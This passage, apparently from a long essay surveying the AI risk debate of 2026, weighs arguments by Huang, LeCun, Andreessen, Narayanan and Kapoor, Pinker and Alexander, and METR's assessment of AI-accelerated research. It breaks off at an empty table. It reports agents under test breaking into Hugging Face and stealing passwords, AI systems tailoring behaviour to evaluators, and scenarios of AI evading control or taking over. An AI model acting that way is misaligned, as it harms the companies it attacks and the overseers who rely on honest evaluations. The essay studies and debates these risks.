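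Huxiu's *黄仁勋为什么对“AI末日论”如此鄙夷* (2026), an essay sympathetic to Huang, adds that he has more to lose from a wrong forecast than researchers who warn of extinction do. He has to order chips and factory capacity based on his forecasts long before he sells anything, so Nvidia loses money if he is wrong. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade loses nothing if the decade passes quietly. The harm falls on people who believed the forecast. The essay says Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists drove American medical students away from the field, although by its own figures the share applying had reached a 25-year low the year before.

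Huang is presumably careful about chip orders because he has money at stake. That gives him no practice at judging the risk of extinction, and if extinction proved his 0% estimate wrong, nobody would be left to penalize him for it.

### Safety as an engineering task

Huang argues for calm because he thinks AI safety resembles other engineering. He told Klein that OpenAI's agents had exposed two problems when they broke into Hugging Face. One was containment, because the testers had not isolated the agents properly. The other was alignment, by which he meant forbidding an agent to use certain methods even when they would achieve its goal. He said that if laboratories say they cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", but he does not believe this condition has been met. Such a shutdown would be stricter than anything Amodei asks for, since Amodei rejects even a pause.

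He treats recursive self-improvement the same way. According to 龙, he described a company improving a model by adding small components without retraining the whole model, and later retraining it on the experience it has gathered. This reasonably describes how to improve a product, but it does not cover full recursive self-improvement, which is what worries Amodei.

The comparison with chips has a similar gap. Engineers check a chip's design against a specification of what it should do, but nobody has a complete specification of good behavior for an AI agent that works alone for days. A list of forbidden methods covers only those somebody thought of, and a more capable agent will find more methods that aren't on the list.

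Huang also wants several outside auditors, so that the decision doesn't rest on one firm's judgment. He compares them to financial auditors, who are independent of the companies they audit. Amodei wants outside evaluators too. Their job would be harder than a financial auditor's, because an accountant can compare a company's books with bank records and agreed rules, while an AI evaluator has to predict what a system will do in new situations. Christiano says that systems already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want.

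Klein asked Huang about a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories wrote that competition makes it very hard for any one company to slow down alone. Huang replied that nobody is pushing the laboratories to ship untested products. He is right that competition doesn't excuse a company that ships something unsafe. But the employees were describing how companies behave under pressure, and they are better placed to judge that than Huang, whose company supplies the laboratories with chips.

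On September 28 Nvidia released its own software for controlling agents. One part, OpenShell, confines an agent and limits its access to files, networks and passwords. The other, Sentry, monitors the agent from separate hardware and can cut it off within milliseconds. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said that from what the company knew, the platform "could have stopped the breach" in July if OpenAI had been using it. If he is right, that is reassuring about the agents of July 2026, but members of the concerned camp doubt that such a barrier would hold a system better at finding flaws than the engineers who built the barrier.

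### LeCun's technical case

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini (2026) writes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three not deeply worried about AI. He told Forlini in October that the recent incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside sandboxes (isolated test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed".

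The sandboxes clearly failed, but the agents' obedience is less comforting than LeCun suggests, because attacking another company to do well on a test is a standard example of misalignment.

LeCun's deeper objection is to language models themselves. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and he thinks general intelligence needs a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system foresee the effects of its actions and plan. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he compared the data available to a large language model and to a child. The model had learned from about 20 trillion bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in more than 1,000 trillion bytes, over 50 times as much as the model. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born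 blind still learn to reason, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a mind needs.

LeCun has also argued that errors build up as a language model writes. If each piece of text has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the model can never recover, an answer *n* pieces long stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 pieces has almost no chance.

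The formula is correct, but its assumption that a model can never recover from a mistake is false. If the model checks its work and repairs 99% of its mistakes, the chance of getting a 10,000-piece answer right rises to about 90%. OpenAI's agents could hardly have broken into Hugging Face if they had been unable to recover from early mistakes. LeCun could still be right that another design will prove better, but the attack shows that systems built on language models can already plan well enough to do damage.

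LeCun thinks that people will eventually build machines with human-level intelligence, and he argues that these would be safe because they would have the goals their designers give them. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that uses its world model to predict the results of possible actions and picks the ones with the lowest "cost". Designers would fix the basic part of that cost, and learning could not change it. They could include guardrails, so that a plan to injure someone would score badly however well it served the task.

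A fixed penalty for injuring people would be an improvement on hoping that training produces the right aims, but much of the difficulty would remain. The penalty only works if the machine can recognize an injury and predict which plans would cause one, and it would have to learn to do both. Even a machine that always applied the penalty could misjudge the world or find a harmful plan that the penalty did not cover. The argument also offers little comfort about the models companies are training now, which LeCun says are not built this way.

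His other argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans seek power because they evolved as social animals competing for status and survival, and that AI has no such history. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a well-known reply that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, which resembles MIRI's point about switching off an AI. When they debated this online that year, LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. So he and Russell disagree less about machines' goals than about how reliably people can write the safeguards.

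### Andreessen's argument

Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is mathematics and computer code that people write, own and control. Living things evolved to fight for survival, and he calls it a category error to expect the same of a machine. Huang similarly told Klein that AI is software with an objective and has no will, according to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*.

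The concerned camp's argument doesn't depend on whether machines have wishes. An agent can steal passwords because they are useful for its task, without wanting anything in the sense Andreessen means, just as the chess engine Stockfish takes pieces.

Andreessen's complaint that the fear of AI is unscientific has more merit. He asks what evidence would show that the believers are wrong. Some warnings do fail this test, including Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents, which the absence of an attack would not refute. Other warnings pass, such as those from the AI Futures Project, which attaches dates and probabilities to its predictions. This let everyone see that its model had gone wrong by November.

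### Whether the alarm does harm

Huang told Klein that talk of doom could scare young people away from college. That harm is possible, but his example is about students who expect AI to take their jobs, which is a different fear from extinction. At a G20 event in September, he argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm", not theoretical harm, and compared AI to cars, which have become safer as the technology advanced. Cars improved partly because people could study crashes and fix the causes, but the concerned camp fears a first AI failure so large that nobody could fix anything afterwards.

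In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. Whether a delay would save lives overall depends on the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could have prevented one in ten of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so, counting only people alive today, the expected deaths would balance if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.075 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is zero will therefore see any delay as purely harmful, while someone who thinks a year of safety research could cut it from 10% to 9% will see the delay as well worth it.

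The harm that warnings cause has to be weighed against the danger itself, so the doubters' case for calm depends on their being right that the danger is negligible.

### Who gains from fear

Many doubters also question why AI companies would warn people about their own products. Huang told CBS that it made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he said he didn't know what those reasons were. Andreessen borrows an old comparison with Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, the bootleggers are executives who want the government to keep out new competitors. David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser on AI, describes the warnings as regulatory capture, in which large companies use public fear to win rules that only they can afford to follow.

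Anthropic certainly had money at stake when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, as investors were expecting its shares to go on sale within weeks. Huxiu reports that the company was valued at $965 billion earlier in the year and filed confidentially for a stock offering in June. Warning that its product may be powerful enough to threaten the world could make a company look valuable, but promising to slow down could just as easily put investors off.

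The timing is weak evidence because Amodei held his views before the offering. The same essay notes that he supported a coordinated slowdown in a February interview, when Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than any company's in modern business history. After Anthropic filed publicly in October, Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* reported that each of the seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges weaken the charge of personal greed, though founders can also want influence or want their company to win.

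Huang charges more specifically that the laboratories are asking for relief from existing laws rather than for new ones. He is partly right, since Amodei does want help with competition law. But the laws Amodei proposed in November would also place new restrictions on Anthropic and its rivals.

LeCun, unexpectedly, disputes the claim that extinction talk is marketing. He told Forlini that when Amodei and Altman say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He thinks Amodei is "deluded" and many safety researchers suffer from "paranoia", so he assumes that they mean what they say. Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that some staff at the leading laboratories and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counseling, taken time off or spoken publicly of their distress because they fear their work could cause serious harm.

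The science writer Philip Ball tries to combine the two explanations. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that Silicon Valley promoted a myth of geniuses building machines beyond ordinary understanding, and did it so well that the geniuses now believe it. This may help explain why reporters gave Coxon so much attention, but it does not explain where the idea of a fast takeoff came from. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded.

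Some of those who gave warnings also risked their own money. Coxon resigned two months before he was due to receive his next batch of Anthropic shares, according to Huxiu. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears for the press. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2024. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he could not have known that it would. These decisions are good evidence that both men were sincere, but not that they were right.

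### Who gains from calm

The doubters also face suspicion of self-interest. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, wrote that Huang was "doubtless talking his agenda and book", meaning that he argues for what he profits from. Huang expects the world's need for computing to grow perhaps a billionfold, and 董 reports his estimate that a large AI data center that costs $50 billion to build can bring in $40 billion to $50 billion a year in rent. A serious slowdown would threaten that business. Huang also has a stake in open models, which anyone can download and run. He says 80% of the AI startups that attracted $400 billion of venture capital in six months use open models, and 龙 reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, where developers share them.

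Huang also has some incentive to support safety work. Hong points out that better protection against rogue agents would also require chips. Huang expects the computing power used to evaluate AI to grow perhaps tenfold, and Nvidia's Sentry runs on the company's own processors. He has suggested that some of the talk of doom is meant to win business for cybersecurity firms. Five days after Scribner reported this, Nvidia was itself selling a defense against rogue agents. Nvidia can profit from most of the safety measures he recommends, but it would lose heavily from a halt.

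LeCun has a commercial interest too. His new company, AMI Labs, builds world models for industry (Constantin 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*), so he stands to gain if customers conclude that language models are a dead end. He held that view long before he founded the company, just as Amodei worried about AI long before Anthropic's stock offering.

Someone's motive affects how much we should rely on their word. If an executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, the warning carries no information, and a listener who thought the chance of catastrophe was 5% should still think so. Discovering the motive is a reason to ignore the warning, but not to lower the estimate to zero. The same goes for an executive who would offer reassurance in either case. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) makes the similar point that AI executives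 may be trying to fool the public and AI may be dangerous anyway.

Motives matter much less when other people can check the claim. Nvidia profits if customers believe its software could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, but independent engineers could test that claim by putting similar agents behind the same barriers and seeing whether they get out.

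## The case that change will be slower

Gradualists accept that AI's abilities are growing fast, but they doubt that the rest of the world will change as quickly. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term can include technologies with large effects. They argue against treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

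Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users found it disappointing. This puzzled Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people who had moved toward their view because of GPT-5 might not have understood the thesis. The thesis is mainly about what happens after a model gains an ability, so a weak model does little to support it and a strong one does little to refute it. This focus also makes the thesis hard to test quickly. The clearest evidence against it would be institutions handing important work to AI within a year or two of AI becoming able to do it.

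### From a model to a changed institution

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, first using those products, and eventually changing institutions to make the most of them. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in slides for the World Bank. The delays in the last column follow the essay's argument.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
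| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Research and compute |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making an ability reliable enough for daily use |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | People learning what the product is good for |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Organizations, laws and habits |

The slides describe a big gap between models and products, because a test of a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. An assistant that books the right flight 19 times out of 20 would score 95% on a test, but few people would trust it with a credit card.

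Mistakes matter more in medicine. The essay discusses a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

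A technology can also spread quickly at first without being used much. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Although these figures are old for this field, they show that the number of users is a poor measure of how much work has changed.

Adaptation usually takes longest. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else. Factories gained much more once each machine had its own motor and the floor was rearranged to suit the flow of work. This took about 40 years from the first power stations because it required new buildings, training and ways of managing people.

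In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's theses. The first two are that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that its progress has strict speed limits. The comparison with factories is imperfect because a motor could not help its owner redesign the building, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the planning and training that adaptation requires.

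A more serious difficulty is that a takeoff might not need society to adopt anything. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without persuading a hospital, a regulator or a customer. An AI might not need to be widely adopted to do harm, either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect that powerful AI will take time to transform the economy, but a weak reason to expect a delay before it is built or does harm.

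### Why they prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and they do not want governments to base policy on it. They argue mainly against nonproliferation, which would restrict the most capable models to a few approved companies. In their view, this would concentrate power and create single points of failure, since one stolen model or one bad decision could undo the protection.

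"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, it recommends improving the filters that catch fraudulent AI-written emails rather than trying to build a model nobody can misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, while a filter can check who sent the email and where its links lead. The paper also calls on governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these measures would be worth having even if the paper's view of AI turned out to be wrong.

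They rely on control to deal with misalignment. Companies can monitor an AI system, give it only the access it needs and build in ways to shut it off, much as they already limit what employees and ordinary software can do. In its reply, the AI Futures Project disagrees that control would be enough without alignment. It also objects to giving some dangers low priority because they are considered speculative.

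Resilience suits harms that people can survive and repair, but an AI takeover is by definition irreparable, so planning to recover afterwards would not help. Many of the same measures would still make a takeover harder to carry out. For example, secure software would leave fewer computers for a swarm of agents to hijack, whoever had launched it.

### The slowest part limits the whole

Some economists reach a similar conclusion without relying on the history of electricity. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University argued in a February 2025 post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, that the more productive AI becomes, the more its effects depend on whatever it has not sped up. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines would still depend on how fast regulators could approve them.

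Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of that work instant. The remaining work still takes 10 days, so the project goes ten times as fast, and improving the automated part further can't speed it up. If AI only made those 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project would take 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI eliminates a share *p* of the time, the project goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast.

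| Share of time eliminated | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

The table shows why a small remainder matters so much, and how quickly the limit rises as the remainder shrinks. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit another tenfold. Even a tenfold speedup would be fast, since a decade of work would take a year.

The formula doesn't determine how long an economy takes to reach the limit. If output rose tenfold over 40 years, about as long as factories took to adapt to electricity, it would grow by about 6% a year. If the same rise took five years, the rate would be 58%. The bottleneck argument therefore can't show that change will be gradual without the argument about adoption.

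As AI makes some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever remains expensive, and Cowen points out that much of the economy already consists of slow, inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidize. He guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. If an economy would otherwise grow 2% a year, that addition would make it about 22% larger after 40 years, a large gain that few people would notice in any single year.

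Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu share Cowen's interest in bottlenecks but expect a very different economy in the end. They helped build Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and then co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In an April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said that talking about an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did advances in transport, agriculture, finance and law, and growth accelerated because all of them improved together. On this view, AI needs more compute, more data and much more real-world experience, which more reasoning in a laboratory can't provide.

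Erdil put his median date for AI that could do everything a remote worker does at about 2045, and Besiroglu put his about five years earlier. Both thought that full automation could eventually make the economy grow many times faster. They gave those dates a year and a half before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Bottlenecks in the economy would also do little to restrain an AI trying to take control. Slow drug approvals delay new medicines, and a university that refuses to use AI limits its own productivity, but neither would stop a swarm of AI agents from taking over a network. The bottlenecks that matter for safety are those on AI research and on the physical resources an AI would need to operate without people.

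### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker shares Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion of superintelligence, and in the autumn of 2026 he argued about it with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The argument began when Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate with money at stake, and Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He wrote that such debates reward clever insults and that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than an audience's vote. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

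Pinker first argues that the scenarios depend on treating intelligence as a single quantity, which people extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence until it amounts to omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument doesn't need such a strong claim about intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He agreed that progress will eventually level off, but said nobody has a good argument for expecting this to happen just below the human level.

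He also offered evidence that different abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in each.

This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning for machines. It is weaker evidence that an AI's abilities will be even across tasks. Newer models have had more data, compute and training of every kind, so their scores would tend to rise together even if the underlying skills had little in common. A model could also outdo every mathematician and still be poor at a task that a takeover would require.

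Alexander added that Pinker had repeatedly underestimated what was coming. In 2022, AI models could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023, he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. These errors are a reason to distrust his sense of where AI's limits lie, but he could still be right that they exist.

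Pinker also argued that a mind can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. The correlations among abilities don't weaken this argument, because even a brilliant scientist has to wait for cells to grow. This is a form of the bottleneck the economists describe, though an AI can also learn a good deal from what people have already observed.

Pinker returned to the subject on November 23 with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The writer Hollis Robbins then satirized the exchange in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), awarding points in the novelist's voice. Three more of the disagreements Robbins covers bear on whether AI will be dangerous.

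Pinker wrote in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that fears of AI confuse intelligence with motivation. He also thought it contradictory to imagine an AI brilliant enough to transform the world but too stupid to understand what people asked for. Alexander holds that a machine can have goals its builders did not intend. There is no contradiction if the AI understands the request but training has given it a different aim, just as an employee can understand a company's rules and still cheat on expenses.

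Pinker and Alexander also disagree about how far AI's dependence on people protects humanity. According to Robbins, Pinker is reassured that people supply the chips and electricity AI runs on, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. *AI 2027* accounts for this dependence. In the passage that opens Pinker's November essay, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. The protection Pinker describes would last only as long as people did the essential work, so the danger depends partly on the speed of construction and automation.

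The third disagreement is about putting numbers on the risk. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker dismissing such figures as "moods with decimal points," a complaint that resembles Huang's and has the same limit. Alexander defends calculating them. Pinker also points to earlier alarms about technology that came to nothing.

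Despite the hostility, the two men have similar views on policy. Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, but neither wants to ban it. This agreement may not last, because Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than humans if alignment research falls short.

### Wrong about speed, right about direction

The philosopher Dan Williams sympathizes with the gradualists but thinks they should concede more than they usually do. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: recursive self-improvement is close, it will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives.

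Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and Williams thinks the best skeptical arguments affect only the speed and scale. They may show that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be less powerful and more uneven, or that society will take longer to change, but they don't show that any of these things won't happen. He calls skepticism "responsible" if it accepts how much AI can already do and doesn't assume that human thought depends on something no machine could reproduce. He counts Pinker and Narayanan among the responsible skeptics.

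In his judgment, none of their arguments is decisive. The most general one is that extraordinary events are rare, so people should start out doubting a forecast of the fastest transformation in history. That is sound advice, but evidence can overcome the initial doubt. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. Their estimate should rise to about 9%, which is low but far too high to ignore.

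Williams thinks there is plenty of such evidence. The length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people, doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. The first rate is about a 3.3-fold increase per year, and the second is an 8- to 16-fold increase. AI has also found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. In the week Williams was writing, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams adds that people who expected AI's abilities to improve rapidly have generally forecast better than their critics.

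Most of this evidence is about AI's abilities, which responsible skeptics already expect to improve. We could learn little from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about how fast hospitals or governments will change. But such a proof does weaken arguments that AI will soon reach some intellectual limit, which skeptics would need in order to dispute the direction of change as well as its speed. Williams concludes that responsible skeptics must accept that the other side may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

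### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which writers from both sides tried to work out how much they disagreed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, perhaps to the point of building swarms of solar collectors around the sun. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect the gradual, year-on-year growth that earlier technologies brought.

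Both sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds what they call strong AGI, a system with the full range of human abilities. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement over whether AI is "normal" is therefore about whether such a system is close.

They also agreed that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, that it might still fail at mundane tasks at the end of the decade, and that it would matter at least as much as the internet. Because nobody has solved alignment, they wrote, people should not let AI make important decisions or control critical systems. They said that companies should be open about their work and accept independent audits, and that governments should build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing. Both sides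 welcomed the spread of AI through the economy, but they thought that a company secretly using AI to rapidly improve itself would be bad, and that governments should watch for it.

Gradualists don't expect an intelligence explosion, but they can still support measures to detect one, because detection takes few resources and a great deal would depend on it if they turned out to be wrong.

### Slower change can still end badly

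Extra time reduces any danger that people can detect early. It helps less if misaligned systems behave well until they can overpower humans, or if competition keeps companies from acting on what they learn.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how a slow takeoff could also go wrong without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions that rely on it can outcompete those that rely on people, and they have less reason to care what people want. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. After several decades, people might be unable to change course, even though every AI system had done what its owner asked.

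This argument is theoretical and does not predict extinction. Laws and voting rights may also protect people more than it assumes, since they can outlast the economic conditions that produced them. But if the argument is right, the careful, piecemeal adoption that gradualists describe is itself a danger, because people would lose influence as AI spread through institutions. People have corrected slow harms before, as when governments banned lead in gasoline after decades of use, but they could do so because those governments still needed their support.

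## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

When an AI company uses its models to do research, the work goes faster and the easy discoveries run out sooner. A fast takeoff requires research to speed up faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. Economists have a simple model of these two effects, and since November 2026 there has also been some independent evidence from inside a leading laboratory.

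### A model of accelerating research

Software efficiency is how much a company's AI can do with a given amount of computing. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort lets the AI do four times as much on the same chips. If *r* is 0.5, the company must quadruple its effort to double efficiency.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, so research effort doubles too. But the remaining discoveries are harder. Setting the difficulty exponent to 1 means that each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that a given effort can sustain:

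pace of progress ∝ effort^*r* ÷ efficiency

Effort and efficiency double together, so each doubling multiplies the pace by 2^*r* ÷ 2, which is 2^(*r* − 1). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the last, or 0.87 times as long when *r* is 1.2 and 1.23 times when *r* is 0.7. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
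|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 39 months | 15 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model, such as a physical limit, stops it. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, even though AI does all the work. But the two cases look much alike at the start. Five doublings take 23 months if *r* is 1.2 and 35 months if it is 0.9, so a company could be well into the process before it knew which case it was in.

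Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is too wide to settle the argument. Each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the one before at the bottom of that range, and about a sixth as long at the top.

The model also leaves out the part of the research that people still do and the chips that companies keep buying. More chips can speed up progress even if *r* is below 1, so showing that software alone cannot sustain an explosion does not rule out a fast takeoff.

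### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Much of the public evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

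Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. The estimate assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI has helped with nothing else. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power reflecting its importance and multiplies the results. Because coding took half the time, its power is 0.5, and research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This figure barely changes if coding is a better or worse substitute for other work, but it drops to about 2 if AI writes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job and helps less with the code that matters most. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5.

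In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent gave a higher figure, reporting about four times the output they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, if taken literally, this would mean the company valued having its AI as much as having no AI but giving every technical employee four hours of working time for each hour that passed. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely in April.

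People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial using data from early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%, while the developers believed they had become about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but their effect has become harder to measure. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a follow-up trial had become unreliable because many developers would no longer take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal suggests the tools had become useful, but it also meant the sample was missing the developers who gained most from them.

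METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to show much, and for counting a missing answer as a "no." In METR's own survey (2026), respondents' median estimate of the gain was 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work and 3 times for its speed. Some of the extra speed evidently goes into work of little value.

Tests with a fixed goal don't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

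In another experiment, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

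Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, then asked various models for a better next step. The best model's choice beat the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the human went wrong, and another copy of Claude did the judging, the figures are better evidence that models are improving than that they have better judgment than people. Anthropic still considers choosing problems a human strength, but argues that this matters less than it seems to because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

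### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

None of this shows how fast Anthropic's models are improving, or how much of the improvement is due to AI. To try to find out, METR staff worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

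Most of the team concluded that, on tasks clear enough to grade, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote another version of the finding, that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

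The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. An index like this can track progress after models have reached the top of any one test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
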